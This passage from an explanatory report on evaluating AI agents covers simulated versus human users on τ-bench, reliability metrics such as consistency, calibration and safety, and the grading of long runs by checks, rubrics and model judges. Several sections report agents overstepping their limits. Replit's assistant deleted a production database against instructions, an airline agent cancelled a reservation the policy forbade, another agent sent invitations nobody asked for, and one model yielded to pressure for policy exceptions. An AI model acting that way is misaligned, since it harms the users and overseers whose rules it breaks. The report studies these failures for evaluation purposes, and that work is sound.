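The 63.6% may itself be too high. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part and filled in the survey carefully enough. When they checked the screening on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. If the screening removed confused or impatient participants more often than others, the remaining conversations were easier for the agent.

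Models also rated the agent more favourably than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its scores were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% of the scale overall. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The benchmark's automatic check often disagreed with participants about whether a task had succeeded. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and judged 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore no more likely to report success when the agent passed than when it failed. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency were also nearly the same in both groups.

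The check may still be useful. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy before discovering that the refund went to the wrong card. A customer may also count a refusal as a failure even though the policy required it. Of the conversations that participants said had failed because of a policy the agent clearly explained, 81% passed the check. Some of the disagreement also comes from errors in the benchmark's answer key. A company needs both correct records, which the check measures, and satisfied customers, which the survey measures.

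### Whom simulated customers resemble

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters which model plays the customer and which people it stands in for. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of nearly 9 points is larger than many of the differences benchmarks report between agents, so two laboratories that use different simulators can't compare their scores directly.

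For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The results for people aged 18 to 34 were as follows:

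| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error of the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant across all ages, even after the researchers accounted for education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with the first group and 33.4% with the second, although the second had only 22 people. Because the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that dialect caused the gap. But a benchmark that reports one score from one simulated customer would not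 show the gap at all.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but in only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer's mistakes or misunderstandings were the most common cause. A developer who studied only the simulated failures could spend too much effort on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping confused customers.

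### Does simulation overestimate or underestimate agents?

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. The agent never succeeded on these with simulated customers, but it did in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. On moderately difficult tasks, simulation overestimated the agent, with 60% success in simulation and 39.0% with people. Zhou and colleagues found that simulation mostly overestimated agents.

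The two studies' overall results agree better than this suggests. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. Simulation was too favourable in both studies, by about 5 points in this one and by up to 14 in the other. These gaps aren't comparable, because the studies used different agents and tasks.

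The underestimation on hard tasks is partly a result of the method. The researchers sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs and then compared people with those same runs. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so any error at the 0% level has to be an underestimate and any error at the 100% level an overestimate. Some tasks also end up at 0% by chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs 33% of the time. When the researchers later reran the simulation with the customer instructed to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, though the new instruction may have caused some of those moves. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting each task's difficulty from its average over all the simulators.

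Part of the effect could still be real. If a simulated customer handles a task in much the same way every time, the agent will tend to always succeed or always fail. People approach the task in different ways, and some will succeed where the simulated customer never does. Running the simulation again on the same 18 tasks would help distinguish this explanation from bad luck.

### Simulated patients

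The British medical trial, in which members of the public used a model to assess a written scenario, provides evidence of such uniformity. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, and asked it to use plain language and not to invent symptoms. GPT-4o discussed each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three models, making 300 conversations.

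In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either all ten times or never. They also did better than people on average, choosing correctly in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%, compared with about 43% and under 34.5% for the human participants.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. In choosing a course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, with wide margins of error. In naming conditions, simulated patients' and people's scores showed no relationship.

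One likely reason is that telling a model it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. The participants often couldn't tell which of the chatbot's suggestions was right, but GPT-4o probably could. A simulated user is least useful when the main risk is the user's ignorance, unless the simulation reproduces it.

### Making simulators more like people

One remedy is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* because models trained to be helpful assistants simulate users poorly, and the problem gets worse as the assistants get better. Their simulators matched human behaviour more closely than earlier methods in conversations about code and mathematics. With a simulator of this kind, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

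A lower score isn't proof that a simulator is realistic, though. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the team's UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's trouble following complicated instructions. Its small size can't fully explain its low index score, since Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 69.5. Training on real conversations has made simulators write more like people in ordinary chat, but nobody has yet shown that it produces realistic customers for tasks like these.

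Another approach is to give the simulator a profile of a particular person. In Dou and colleagues' study, 107 people worked through a mathematics problem or wrote a document with one of nine models and then rated it. Without a profile, simulated users in the mathematics conversations wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Profiles of how each person wrote and interacted reduced this to 24. The correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

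The researchers had extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulators were then supposed to match. A developer testing a new product has no such conversations to draw on and would have to write the profiles from guesswork or from other people's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues tried something closer to this on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration when the agent made mistakes:

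| Behaviour | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulated customers became less polite and revealed less at the start, but they became less realistic in other ways. Their index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

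Seshadri and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite lowered the calibration error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but raised it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved the match for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and worsened it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Instructions like these can correct a specific behaviour, but an evaluator has to check what else they change.

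### Using simulators alongside people

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulated users and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The evaluator then reports whether the main conclusions hold with people. The human conversations used for this check should not be the ones used to improve the simulator. Otherwise the simulator may match only those particular people.

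The size of the human sample determines how small an overestimate the check can detect. If an agent succeeds in about 64% of conversations with people, 100 independent conversations give a margin of error of about 9 points, which is enough to detect an overestimate of 14 points but not one of 5. Using 500 conversations would reduce the margin to about 4 points and cost roughly $3,000 at the prices Dou and colleagues paid. The check also covers only the agents that people talk to. Subtracting 14 points from another agent's simulated score assumes that simulation inflates both agents' scores by the same amount.

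Comparing agents without trusting their absolute scores requires the same assumption, which could easily fail. If one agent is good at drawing missing details out of customers and another isn't, a simulated customer who volunteers everything would hide the first agent's advantage. Neither study of τ-bench can show how often this happens, because in each, people talked to only one agent.

Dou and colleagues' correlations are more encouraging because their participants used nine different models. But each correlation covers 27 combinations of model and difficulty level or document type. If people and simulated users both give higher ratings on easy problems, the correlation will be high even if they disagree somewhat about which model is better.

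*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a more direct test, from a project called CollabLLM. Its researchers used simulated users to train a small Llama model to consider how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation. They then had 201 people write documents with AI assistants. Those who used the trained model rated both their documents and the conversation more highly than those who used the original, and worked more efficiently. The improvement carried over to people even though the researchers noticed that real users wrote in shorter fragments, showed more emotion and changed direction more unexpectedly than the simulated ones. This is good evidence that simulation can identify the better of two quite different assistants for writing documents. For agents with similar scores, or for work such as customer service, evaluators would need to have people use at least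 two of the agents and check that they rank in the same order as they did with simulated users.

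## Robustness, predictability and severity of failure

An agent that passes the same test in all 20 runs has shown that it can repeat a success under fixed conditions. In use, conditions change when, for example, customers word the same request differently, a search times out, or a database starts returning dates in a new format. Failures also differ in severity. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and pass^k would count that the same as a misspelt name.

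Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the Replit case and set out a broader way to test agents. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge equipment, and found four recurring concerns:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing changes.
- Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change.
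- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. The term doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the agent's values.

They measure these with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

### Consistency

If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs at task *t* that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average of (2*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks

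The steady agent with a 70% average always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so it scores 1. The erratic agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, so it should score 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or 0.16. The score equals 1 − 4*W*, so it gives the same information as the within-task variance *W* from the previous section.

Testing an agent only a few times makes it look more consistent than it is, because an erratic agent will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck. If *C* is the true consistency score and *K* is the number of runs per task, the measured score averages *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*. With five runs, the erratic agent would average about 0.33, twice its true score, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

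An earlier draft of the paper calculated outcome consistency with a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Four successes in five runs scored the same as three, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains the correction. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their article about the draft, but that range came from the old formula.

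Two agents with the same outcomes can work in different ways, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare trajectories. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and then tests it in one run, but tests before editing in another. Both runs use each type of action the same number of times, so the agent scores 1 for the distribution of its actions. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes, so it scores only 0.33 for their order. A company that has to audit an agent's work may care about the order even when both runs succeed.

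Resource consistency measures how little an agent's use of resources, such as money, time and tool calls, varies between runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation between runs by the mean. If *v* is the average of these ratios, the score is *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>. An agent scores 0.78 if the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean for every resource.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, the researchers run the tasks under normal conditions, change one thing, and run them again:

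robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% has a ratio of 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%. Readers therefore need both the ratio and the accuracy, because a poor agent can still have a high ratio.

Rabanser and colleagues reword the instructions, make some tool calls fail, and alter the format of tools and data without changing the content. For example, a field called "reservation_id" becomes "reservationId", and "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM".

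### Predictability

After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its work is correct. Calibration measures whether these numbers match its success rate. The researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence. If group *b* contains a share *w<sub>b</sub>* of the answers, with average confidence *c<sub>b</sub>* and success rate *y<sub>b</sub>*, then

calibration = 1 − Σ<sub>b</sub> *w<sub>b</sub>* |*y<sub>b</sub>* − *c<sub>b</sub>*|

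The steady agent could get a perfect score by saying "70%" after every task. That would be true on average, but it wouldn't help a company decide which results to check. For that, the agent needs high discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If ties count as half, saying "70%" every time gives a discrimination of 0.5, the same as guessing.

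The Brier score combines the two by penalising the squared difference between confidence and result. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone as their overall measure of predictability, although such a measure should be independent of accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an agent can improve its score by succeeding more often, without getting better at predicting when it will fail.

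### Safety and the overall score

A language model, GPT-4o, reads each trajectory and looks for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. For the other runs, the researchers give the worst violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. Then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

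The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 99% of runs and causes the worst kind of harm in the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the disasters would lower the total by only 0.0025.

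Scoring safety separately doesn't fully solve this, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs also scores 0.99. A company deciding whether to use either agent would need the number of violations at each severity level, which the paper also reports.

*Claw-Eval*, a benchmark by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter rule. It multiplies the rest of the score by a safety score that drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, so an agent can't make up for a forbidden deletion by doing the rest of the job well. Ye and colleagues also found that a language model judge missed 12 of the 27 violations that their full grading system caught. GPT-4o may also have missed some violations.

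### What the tests found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The plan was to run each task five times, reword each instruction in five ways, and give each tool call a 20% chance of a fault.

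Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

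The dashboard's separate pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show how the parts of the score changed on τ-bench:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
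| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku has an overall reliability of 0.70 even though it fails four times out of five, because it fails consistently and has few successes to lose when conditions change. The overall score should always be read alongside accuracy.

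These figures fit three runs per task, not five, because 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5% are 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78, the total for 26 tasks run three times each. On that basis, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so the difference in their outcome consistency reflects a single task. Claude 3 Haiku failed every run on at least 16 of the 26 tasks.

Reliability on τ-bench has improved much less than accuracy in absolute terms, but only somewhat less relative to the room each had to improve. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, overall reliability rose by only 0.19, while accuracy rose by 59 percentage points. Reliability started much closer to its maximum, however, and its distance from a perfect score shrank by about three-fifths, compared with about three-quarters for accuracy.

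Most of that gain came from the Brier score, however, which tends to rise with accuracy. An agent with GPT-5.5's accuracy would score about 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time, and GPT-5.5 did no better. GPT-5.2 scored 0.70 but would have scored about 0.76 by stating 60% every time. The better Brier scores therefore don't show that the models' stated confidence has become a much better guide to which results a company should check.

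The dashboard had no newer models in late November 2026, so it had no results for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which have made large gains on the work benchmarks described earlier. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models to the draft's results, and these models followed the same pattern. The researchers also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark.

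### Rewording and technical faults

The dashboard's robustness scores, averaged over the 15 models and both benchmarks, are 0.97 for faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures but have trouble with rephrased requests.

The faults were much milder than the 20% rate suggests. When the test software triggers a fault, the software itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three attempts fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. Most of the other faults only cause a short delay. A score near 1 shows that agents can handle occasional errors, but provides little evidence about how they would handle a serious outage.

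Ye and colleagues tested harsher conditions, and in the most severe, 60% of tool calls failed or were slow. For each of three models, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share solved in all three runs fell by up to 24 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, that share fell from about 71% to 56.5%. Agents can often work around faults in at least one of three attempts, but they do so less reliably in the single attempt a customer usually gets.

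Recovering from a fault can also cause damage. A request may time out after the server has already carried it out, so an agent that retries without checking could send a customer the same message twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests agents on such faults. When faults became more frequent, an ordinary agent's success at activating a customer's account fell from 92% to 64%. With software that verified its tool calls, the agent succeeded every time. On an invoicing task, the ordinary agent still succeeded 96% of the time, so the effect of faults depends heavily on the task.

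Rewording may be less of a problem than the scores suggest. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts in the style of a hurried user, for example "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". It was told to keep the meaning but didn't always do so. In an example from a stronger rewording setting, which the main results don't use, a customer with "3 checked bags" becomes one with "a few bags with me---three total". The new version doesn't say the bags are checked, so an agent could reasonably book fewer checked bags.

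Strict grading can also exaggerate the effect of rewording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from graders that rejected correct answers because they were worded differently. GAIA compares answers with a stored text, allowing only for differences in format, while τ-bench checks the database. This may be one reason rewording hurt results more on GAIA.

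Rabanser and colleagues suggest another explanation: τ-bench offers few valid courses of action, so an agent that slightly misreads a request still has a good chance of picking the right one. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead to a different web search and affect every later step. Marking the GAIA answers by meaning instead of wording would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### When an agent knows it will fail

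Asking an agent for its confidence at the end of a run can help a company decide whether to accept the work, but by then the company has already paid for the run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Across five models and three benchmarks, discrimination averaged 0.85 at the end but no more than 0.60 halfway through.

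Agents often change direction during a run. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches. But the fourth search, which combined two of the clues, led it to the right man, and it finished at 95%. Stopping the run when its confidence was lowest would have lost a correct answer. Li and colleagues got better results by letting runs finish and restarting those that ended with low confidence.

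Training can provide earlier warnings of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on records of its past runs in three simulated environments. Discrimination at individual steps rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

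This would be enough for the steady agent, whose failures depend entirely on the task, but it wouldn't help with the erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on every task. A company using the erratic agent would need some sign that a particular run had gone wrong.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Better models will bring some outcome consistency anyway, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, and a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. An agent with average accuracy *a* can't have a true outcome consistency score below (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

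Accuracy doesn't measure how serious an agent's failures are. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day with 99% accuracy still fails 100 times a day, and those failures could be misspelled names or deleted accounts. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unattended agents in high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering. At 99.999%, the same agent would fail about once every ten days. They accept that they could be too pessimistic, since a straight line through the draft's results would reach perfect reliability in three years. But they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last, which would make progress much slower than that.

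Another objection is that people often want variety. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use, and a programmer may benefit from an agent that tries several approaches. This is a good reason to leave trajectory consistency out of the score for creative work, as Rabanser and colleagues allow. It doesn't apply to outcome consistency, which only records whether each run succeeds. An assistant could write five different stories and still score 1 if the user was happy with all of them.

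The equal weights are harder to defend. A review of the draft on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, points out that a bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about varying costs, and that related metrics could count the same strength twice. The weights matter because a model's rank can differ widely between dimensions. Averaged over both benchmarks, GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 models on predictability but joint eleventh on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues offer equal weights as a default and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their own purpose, so the dashboard's single ranking is of limited use to any particular buyer.

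The choice of dimensions is less arbitrary. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also separates consistency, robustness to rewording and tolerance of faults, though it doesn't include predictability or severity.

The narrow range of tasks is the most serious limitation. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's page for the model, so a third benchmark could produce quite different results. With only 26 airline tasks, the model's 79.5% accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points as an estimate for airline requests in general. The researchers also used just one scaffold per benchmark. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, which could make some newer models look less consistent by comparison.

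The results are good evidence that accuracy alone does not fully describe these agents, but much weaker evidence about how fast agents in general are becoming reliable.

### Checked work and unattended work

How much reliability an agent needs depends on what happens to its output. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion before it affects anything. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why coding assistants could become popular despite being unreliable. A customer-service agent, by contrast, can send a refund to the wrong account before anyone checks it.

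Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and fails on 100. All 100 failures take effect if nobody checks the results first, but only ten do if a person checks every result and catches nine failures in ten.

Good discrimination reduces the amount of checking. Suppose the company can check only the 200 results in which the agent is least confident, and the checker catches every failure among them. If those results contain 80 of the 100 failures, 20 get through. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether its results are correct, the 200 results will contain about 20 failures, and about 80 will get through. The agent's accuracy is 90% in both cases.

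Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unattended work. A company could also give the agent more freedom for some actions than for others, for example by letting it look up bookings by itself but requiring a person to approve refunds.

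## Grading long, multi-step runs

A company has to know which of an agent's runs succeeded before it can decide how much freedom to give the agent. A program can usually grade a single-turn reply by comparing it with a stored answer. But a long run produces dozens of messages and actions, so two graders that look at different parts of it can reach opposite verdicts.

### One cancelled reservation, four graders

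In a run on τ²-bench, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy didn't allow it, but the agent cancelled the reservation anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Im (2026) uses this run in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* to show how graders differ.

A check of the final state fails the run, because the reservation should still be active. The check takes almost no compute, but somebody has to work out the correct final state of every task in advance, which a company can't do for new requests from real customers. It also misses anything that leaves no trace in the database. In 24 of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing there, so an agent that never answered the customer could pass. *Veritas* (2026) points out that the check can't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing in these tasks.

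Written criteria split the judgement into yes-or-no questions. For this run, they might ask whether the agent looked up the reservation, confirmed the customer's identity, stayed polite and left the reservation in place. If criterion *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*

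The score gives credit for partly successful work, and the individual answers show where the agent lost marks. But with four equally weighted criteria, the agent could score 75% despite the forbidden cancellation, unless a forbidden action sets the whole score to zero, as in *Claw-Eval*. Good criteria also take experts a lot of time to write. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis, and its 718 conversations needed 6,901 criteria. A language model drafted most of them, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added many of their own.

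A model can judge whether a run succeeded by reading the transcript, without an answer key and at little cost. Im spent $5.10 to have GPT-4.1 mini judge 2,160 runs with the relevant policy document in its prompt. But a judge may pass a run because the conversation went smoothly, and the judge in Im's study did pass the run with the cancelled reservation.

Human experts can weigh the policy, the conversation and the database together, but they are the slowest and most expensive graders, and they don't always agree. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs for whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. They disagreed on at least one label in 62 runs and settled these disagreements by discussion. They initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of runs. Agreeing on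 a clearer definition raised this to 74%.

The final labels included 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 that were correct in every respect. The table shows how the automatic graders did on these, with the judges reading complete transcripts:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final state | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
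| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule only checks whether the agent changed the database in a task that called for a change. It caught every forbidden change, but it doesn't distinguish a correct refund from one of the wrong amount. It missed 29 other wrong decisions about the database, and in 25 of them the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

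The policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter, but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. GPT-4.1 mini was too lenient and passed almost every run. Im estimates that, across all 2,160 runs, its verdicts matched the human labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly 58.4% of the time. Passing every run would have matched the labels 56.8% of the time, and the final-state check matched them 81.8% of the time. But when GPT-4.1 mini judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a judge's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy.

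The percentages are based on only eleven forbidden changes, judges that all came from OpenAI, and human labels from two people at one organisation. They could be quite different with other judges or agents.

### How far to trust a model judge

Two graders who pass most runs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, corrects for this. If *a* is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes a run, then

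κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a model judge and an automatic check agreed on 74% of 99 customer-service conversations. Two graders passing conversations at random, at the same rates as these two, would have agreed on about 71%, so the kappa was only 0.09.

Judges do much better when they answer specific questions. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions about whether agents had met individual criteria, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge agreed with each other about as often. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, reports a kappa of 0.89 for individual criteria. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as which files a coding agent had read. They struggled to decide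 whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking all its actions through a long log.

Rein and colleagues used a panel of three models and took the majority verdict. The panel's kappa with individual clinicians averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. This shows that the panel could stand in for a clinician in applying criteria that clinicians had written. It doesn't show that the models are more expert than the clinicians, because a majority of three cancels out some individual mistakes.

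Judges also go wrong when they lack evidence. Im tested a model that checked each database change before the agent could make it. To save space, the software showed this model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the status of the customer's order came at character 950, so the model kept rejecting a legitimate change on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that can gather evidence themselves, and such a judge could have looked up the order. But the judges of the forbidden changes in the table had the complete transcripts, so evidence alone wouldn't have been enough in those cases.

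A developer can test a judge without collecting human labels by taking a good trajectory, damaging it in a known way, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses this method to check whether judges favour longer trajectories or overlook wrong values in a tool call. The method tests only for the kinds of damage the developer thought of.

### The result or the trajectory

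Grading only the result leaves the agent free to choose its own method. Coding agents can fix the same bug in different ways, and a grader that expected particular steps would fail a good solution nobody had foreseen. It might also penalise an agent for a mistake it noticed and corrected. Im and the second annotator decided that a run complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had corrected mistakes along the way.

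But an agent can achieve the right result and still do damage. In an example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11am. The agent moves it but also sends external partners new invitations, which the user hadn't asked for. A check of the meeting's time would pass this run. A broader check of the final state could catch the invitations, but only if its designer had thought to include them.

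Trajectories can also reveal a weakness that the test happened not to punish much. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4 Turbo on τ-bench's airline tasks. The two models succeeded in all five runs about equally often. But in tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A company whose customers argued more than the simulated ones would have had good reason to prefer Gemini. (The comparison covers 13 tasks, and a model judge identified the cases.)

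The paper argues that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeds through a shortcut may fail after a small change in the environment. This is its reply to the objection that a working shortcut shows ability because only results matter in the real world. The reply is convincing for shortcuts that exist only because the task is a test, but it doesn't justify marking down an unusual method that would work just as well in use.

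Grading a conversation by its result requires a definition of the result. *DistressBench* marks only the chatbot's last reply, because that is the reply the user is left with. Crediting earlier replies as well would count another 13.5% of the criteria as met. Rein and colleagues read 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but left out some of the help that clinicians had specified. In 21% of those with several turns, the model had pointed the user towards help earlier but left it out of the last reply. A user could scroll up and find it, but someone in a crisis might not. Marks based on the last reply also agreed better with the clinicians' labels, with a kappa of 0.81 compared with 0.61. This can't settle which method is better, because Rein and colleagues had told the clinicians to mark the last reply.

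### Which turn was at fault

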